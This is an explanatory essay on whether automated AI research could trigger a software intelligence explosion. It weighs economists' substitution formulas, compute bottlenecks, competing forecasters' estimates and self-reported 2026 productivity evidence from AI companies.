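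Another interviewee expected a change as large as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought that abundant thinking would greatly speed up the exploratory work. Such a speed-up is plausible if the next big idea resembles the transformer, whose published experiments needed only a few graphics cards. But if it resembles reasoning models, faster thinkers could have the idea early and still have to wait for a base model strong enough to test it.

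## What forecasters of automated AI research take from this history

Forecasters use this history to judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. AI systems would improve algorithms, and the better algorithms would make the AI systems more capable, all on a fixed stock of chips. Thinking would become abundant, but the compute for experiments would not grow. Much of the argument is therefore about how far thinking can replace compute, and it often starts from a formula that economists use to describe substitution between workers and machines.

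### A formula for labour and compute

Economists call the formula a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research, it is

pace of progress = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and labour are interchangeable when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a), so extra labour always helps, though less and less.

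When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and only the compute term remains, so compute limits the pace to at most a^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster progress becomes with fixed compute and equal weights.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
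| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He was responding to an Epoch AI post that cited an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of six, and the pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find. The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speedup between about 2 and 100 times.

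Equal weights may overstate labour's importance. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget well, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is one third, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

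Davidson thinks ρ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The table shows how risky it is to extrapolate that far. With ten times the labour, progress is 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in messy data. With 100,000 times the labour, progress is 5.5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 316 times as fast at ρ = 0.

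The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. He adds that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually adopt methods that suit the inputs they have. This can take years in factories, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

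He also argues that compute matters to researchers only because it lets them run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can train twice as many of those models on the same chips. Both inputs would therefore grow during an explosion. Some ways of improving AI, such as writing better software around a finished model, need few large experiments. Progress could continue even if only one of these ways still worked.

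Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but this range rests heavily on his view of how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and he works backwards from those speeds to ρ. The range therefore mostly restates his intuition rather than providing independent evidence for it. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

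He gives a 10–40% chance to an explosion in which effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. That is ten and a half years of progress in one if software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, but only five if it normally becomes ten times as efficient. A ceiling of 5.7 would rule out the explosion at the slower pace and barely permit it at the faster one, even if ideas did not become harder to find. Whether the explosion is possible therefore depends on the normal pace of software progress, which is very uncertain, as well as on ρ.

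### Compute or large experiments?

AI's history fits this formula badly if ρ is far below zero. Research compute has grown ten-million-fold since AlexNet. Suppose ρ is −0.4, labour and compute mattered equally in 2012, and research labour has since grown tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work in larger teams. Compute would now be so abundant that doubling it would speed up progress by only 0.2%, while unlimited labour would make progress about a million times faster.

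Neither result is believable, since companies still pay enormous sums for more compute. If we instead assume that labour and compute matter equally today, the same ρ gives a ceiling of 5.7. But that would mean compute was extremely scarce in 2012 and extra researchers were almost useless, which also seems unlikely.

A sceptic can avoid this problem by counting near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, instead of compute. Davidson's example is an experiment that uses 1% of a laboratory's compute. If the number of such experiments has stayed the same since 2012, again with ten times as much labour and ρ at −0.4, progress would now be 2.4 times as fast as in 2012. Unlimited labour could make it only another 2.3 times as fast. This version is far more believable because labour's weight today would be about 28%, close to its estimated share of spending.

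Davidson replies that small experiments may be enough, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago.

The second reply is weaker for a single company. If a company uses half as much compute for experiments as for its biggest run, it can do 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, however big the run becomes. The total across companies may have fallen mainly because fewer of them can compete at the frontier.

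By the earlier estimate, final training runs took about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute in 2024, so an experiment at 1% of its largest run would have cost at most $5 million. At that cost, the other $4.5 billion could have paid for 900 experiments. That many a year is plenty for a small team, but an automated company with 200,000 researchers would have fewer than one for every 200 of them.

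This limit would probably matter most for discoveries that need a capable model to test, like reasoning training, and much less for ones like the transformer.

### What the slow company can show

Greenblatt and Lifland compare slow, normal and automated companies without using a formula. They guess that a company with far less time and fewer, weaker staff would progress at least ten times more slowly, and they expect a symmetrical gain from far more and faster researchers.

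The formula can be used to check that symmetry. Losing time and staff cuts the slow company's effective labour by a factor of about 150, counting the fivefold loss of staff as threefold, as they do. The automated company's labour rises by about the same factor. The results below use equal weights and leave out the quality of the researchers.

| ρ | Slow company's progress | Automated company's progress |
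|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times less | 12 times more |
| −0.2 | 22 times less | 6.7 times more |
| −0.4 | 36 times less | 4.1 times more |

All three rows are consistent with the guess that the slow company would do at least ten times worse. As in the delay models, this does not show how much would be gained from faster researchers.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two changes might not be symmetric. People need time to start a project and switch between tasks, so they may achieve much less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. Having a few excellent researchers may also matter more than making everyone excellent. The slow company loses its best people, while the automated company gets many more researchers as good as the normal company's best.

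Greenblatt and Lifland mainly defend their view by imagining aliens who have the same computers as we do but think 50 times as slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as our median researcher. These aliens could also suppose that thinking faster would hardly help them, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to think our position is different without specific evidence that the benefits of faster thinking run out at human speed.

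The aliens would take so long to write each experiment that much of their compute would sit idle, and they would have little reason to buy more. Human researchers, by contrast, often complain that they have too little compute. This suggests that experiments already limit people more than they would limit the aliens, but it doesn't show how much more could be gained from faster thinking.

The slow company would also struggle partly because its methods were designed for researchers who think at normal speed. If everyone had always thought slowly, the field would have developed methods that needed less labour and more compute, such as automated searches over many designs. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm from slow thinking, and so the expected gain from fast thinking.

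### The case for compute from the same history

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu draw the opposite lesson. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu said that traditional software had become about 30% more efficient each year, roughly matching the improvement in hardware. Progress in AI algorithms accelerated in the deep learning era, just as training compute started growing faster. He also said that innovations tend to come from labs with many GPUs. Many of the most important ones, including the transformer, FlashAttention and the rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, help researchers use their hardware more effectively.

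The timing of deep learning's advances suggests that compute mattered, but money and researchers also poured into the field during the same years. Laboratories with many GPUs can also pay the highest salaries, so their record doesn't show whether the hardware or the researchers mattered. The transformer, at least, did not need a huge laboratory. It was designed to use parallel hardware well, which helps explain why people wanted it in 2017, but not why they couldn't have found it a few years earlier.

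Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute. Erdil replied that either compute or ideas can be the limit, so a laboratory with a poor strategy can waste its chips. That is a good answer, but it also means that we can't measure how well thinking replaces compute simply by comparing laboratories.

Patel then described a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute. With equal weights, the formula gives about a tenth at ρ = −0.4 and less than a fifth at ρ = 0, so these researchers think compute matters less than either version implies. Erdil pointed out that a researcher who loses compute can still use discoveries made by people who kept theirs. Nobody has seen how much progress a whole industry would make with a thirtieth of its compute.

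Experiments inside companies might help settle this. Besiroglu said that some laboratories give different teams different amounts of compute and staff, but to his knowledge they have not published the results. Even those results might be weak evidence about automation, because companies rarely change one input by a large factor while keeping the other fixed. He described the available data as quite poor.

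Their scepticism also depends on when they expect capable AI. Erdil guessed that a system able to do any remote job would arrive around 2045. When Patel asked what would follow if human-level AI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu thought a software-only explosion would be quite likely. Arrival that early would mean software had achieved a great deal without much more compute.

### How scale-dependent gains affect the forecast

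Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains why scale-dependent improvements like the transformer complicate the usual forecasts of an explosion.

Forecasts of automated AI research often depend on the return to research, r. Each time researchers double the total effort ever spent on AI software, the software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so the time stays the same. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 41% more work than the last and about 30% less time. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last and twice as long.

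Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, a figure from a study that Ho led. He now guesses that the figure is about ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If the same amount of research produced that much more progress, r must be higher, and an explosion looks more likely.

But these estimates usually attribute the whole gain to researchers. If much of it came from applying a few scale-dependent ideas in ever larger training runs, growing compute was partly responsible. That part of the gain would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger, so r would be lower and an explosion less likely.

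Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. In the usual one, a system's capability is the quality of its algorithms, A, multiplied by its training compute, T. In an extreme scale-dependent one, it is

capability = min(A, T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, the usual model gives 1,000 and the extreme one gives 100. Doubling A doubles the first result but leaves the second unchanged, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Under the extreme model, automated researchers could make major discoveries and still have to wait for more chips to use them.

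The paper also suggests a way around this limit. Companies may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have a stronger reason to look for ideas that improve small runs. The past is weak evidence of how many such ideas exist, since the best-funded researchers had less reason to look for them.

Ho notes that better training data could also weaken the limit if its benefits depend less on scale. After considering both sides, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, and he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks and Davidson doubts them, but Ho's estimate is within Davidson's range of 10–40%.

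### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates without any growth in labour or compute if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of software efficiency > 1

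They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and scores, or about 15 points for every tenfold rise in efficiency. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

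Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. If that whole gain came over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR, which evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2–4% per point.

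The threshold is uncertain, though. If Ho is right that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, as the MIT experiments suggest for small runs, the threshold rises above 40%. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last five points, each of those points would have raised it by about 15%.

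Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published other signs of faster research, all of them self-reported.

| Measure | Reported change | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
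| Claude's success against human researchers in choosing the next step of a project | From 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the figures for Anthropic's code and OpenAI's compute, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the results of the test on choosing the next step. That test is the most relevant here because it measures research judgement, which would have saved the most time in many of the historical cases. But it covers single decisions at difficult points in existing projects, and choosing a promising project may be much harder.

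Writing more code does not speed up research by the same factor. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's figure shows how much the company now wants AI for coding, but it doesn't measure the resulting progress.

Public tests depend less on a company's own judgement. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing research is useful, but it doesn't involve the uncertainty about what to try, which slowed many of the earlier discoveries.

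METR has also tested AI agents on a task closer to original research, speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. The curve of the agents' progress against spending came from a single run, and newer systems may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more AI labour is equivalent to more human labour.

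Trammell thinks the outcome also depends on how quickly the methods for coordinating AI researchers improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, an explosion could proceed as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion would be slower. If they improve only just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation would raise the growth rate once, but the rate would not keep rising.

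### What each side would expect by late 2028

Nobody in this debate has to expect an explosion within two years, because AI research may not be fully automated by then. In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that if automated researchers sped up algorithmic progress more than 20-fold, at least three years' worth of overall AI progress would follow within one year. If both forecasts are right, the acceleration could be obvious by late 2029, and some of it might appear before the end of 2028.

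The economic models allow for a slower route. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to explosive growth within six years. In the simulation, economic growth funds further research, so the result does not depend on hardware staying fixed. The result would be compatible with two years of fast but unspectacular progress.

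Sceptics expect AI to do a growing share of AI research without progress speeding up to match. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

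Their disagreement leads to different expectations for several things that people could measure.

| What to measure | If thinking can largely replace compute | If large experiments are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity over the next 16 index points | More than a ninefold rise | A rise of fourfold or less |
| Software progress if training runs stop growing | Continues or accelerates | Slows noticeably |
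| Extra spending on AI agents for one research problem | Keeps producing improvements | Soon stops helping |
| New methods from laboratories with few chips | Become more common | Become rarer |

The ninefold row depends on the assumptions in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so a smaller rise would not be conclusive. A pause in the growth of training runs would be more informative, because compute and algorithms have improved together for most of deep learning's history. If software kept improving at its old rate during the pause, Erdil and Besiroglu's reading of that history would look much weaker. If software progress slowed instead, while AI systems were doing more of the research, Davidson would have good reason to lower his estimate of ρ.
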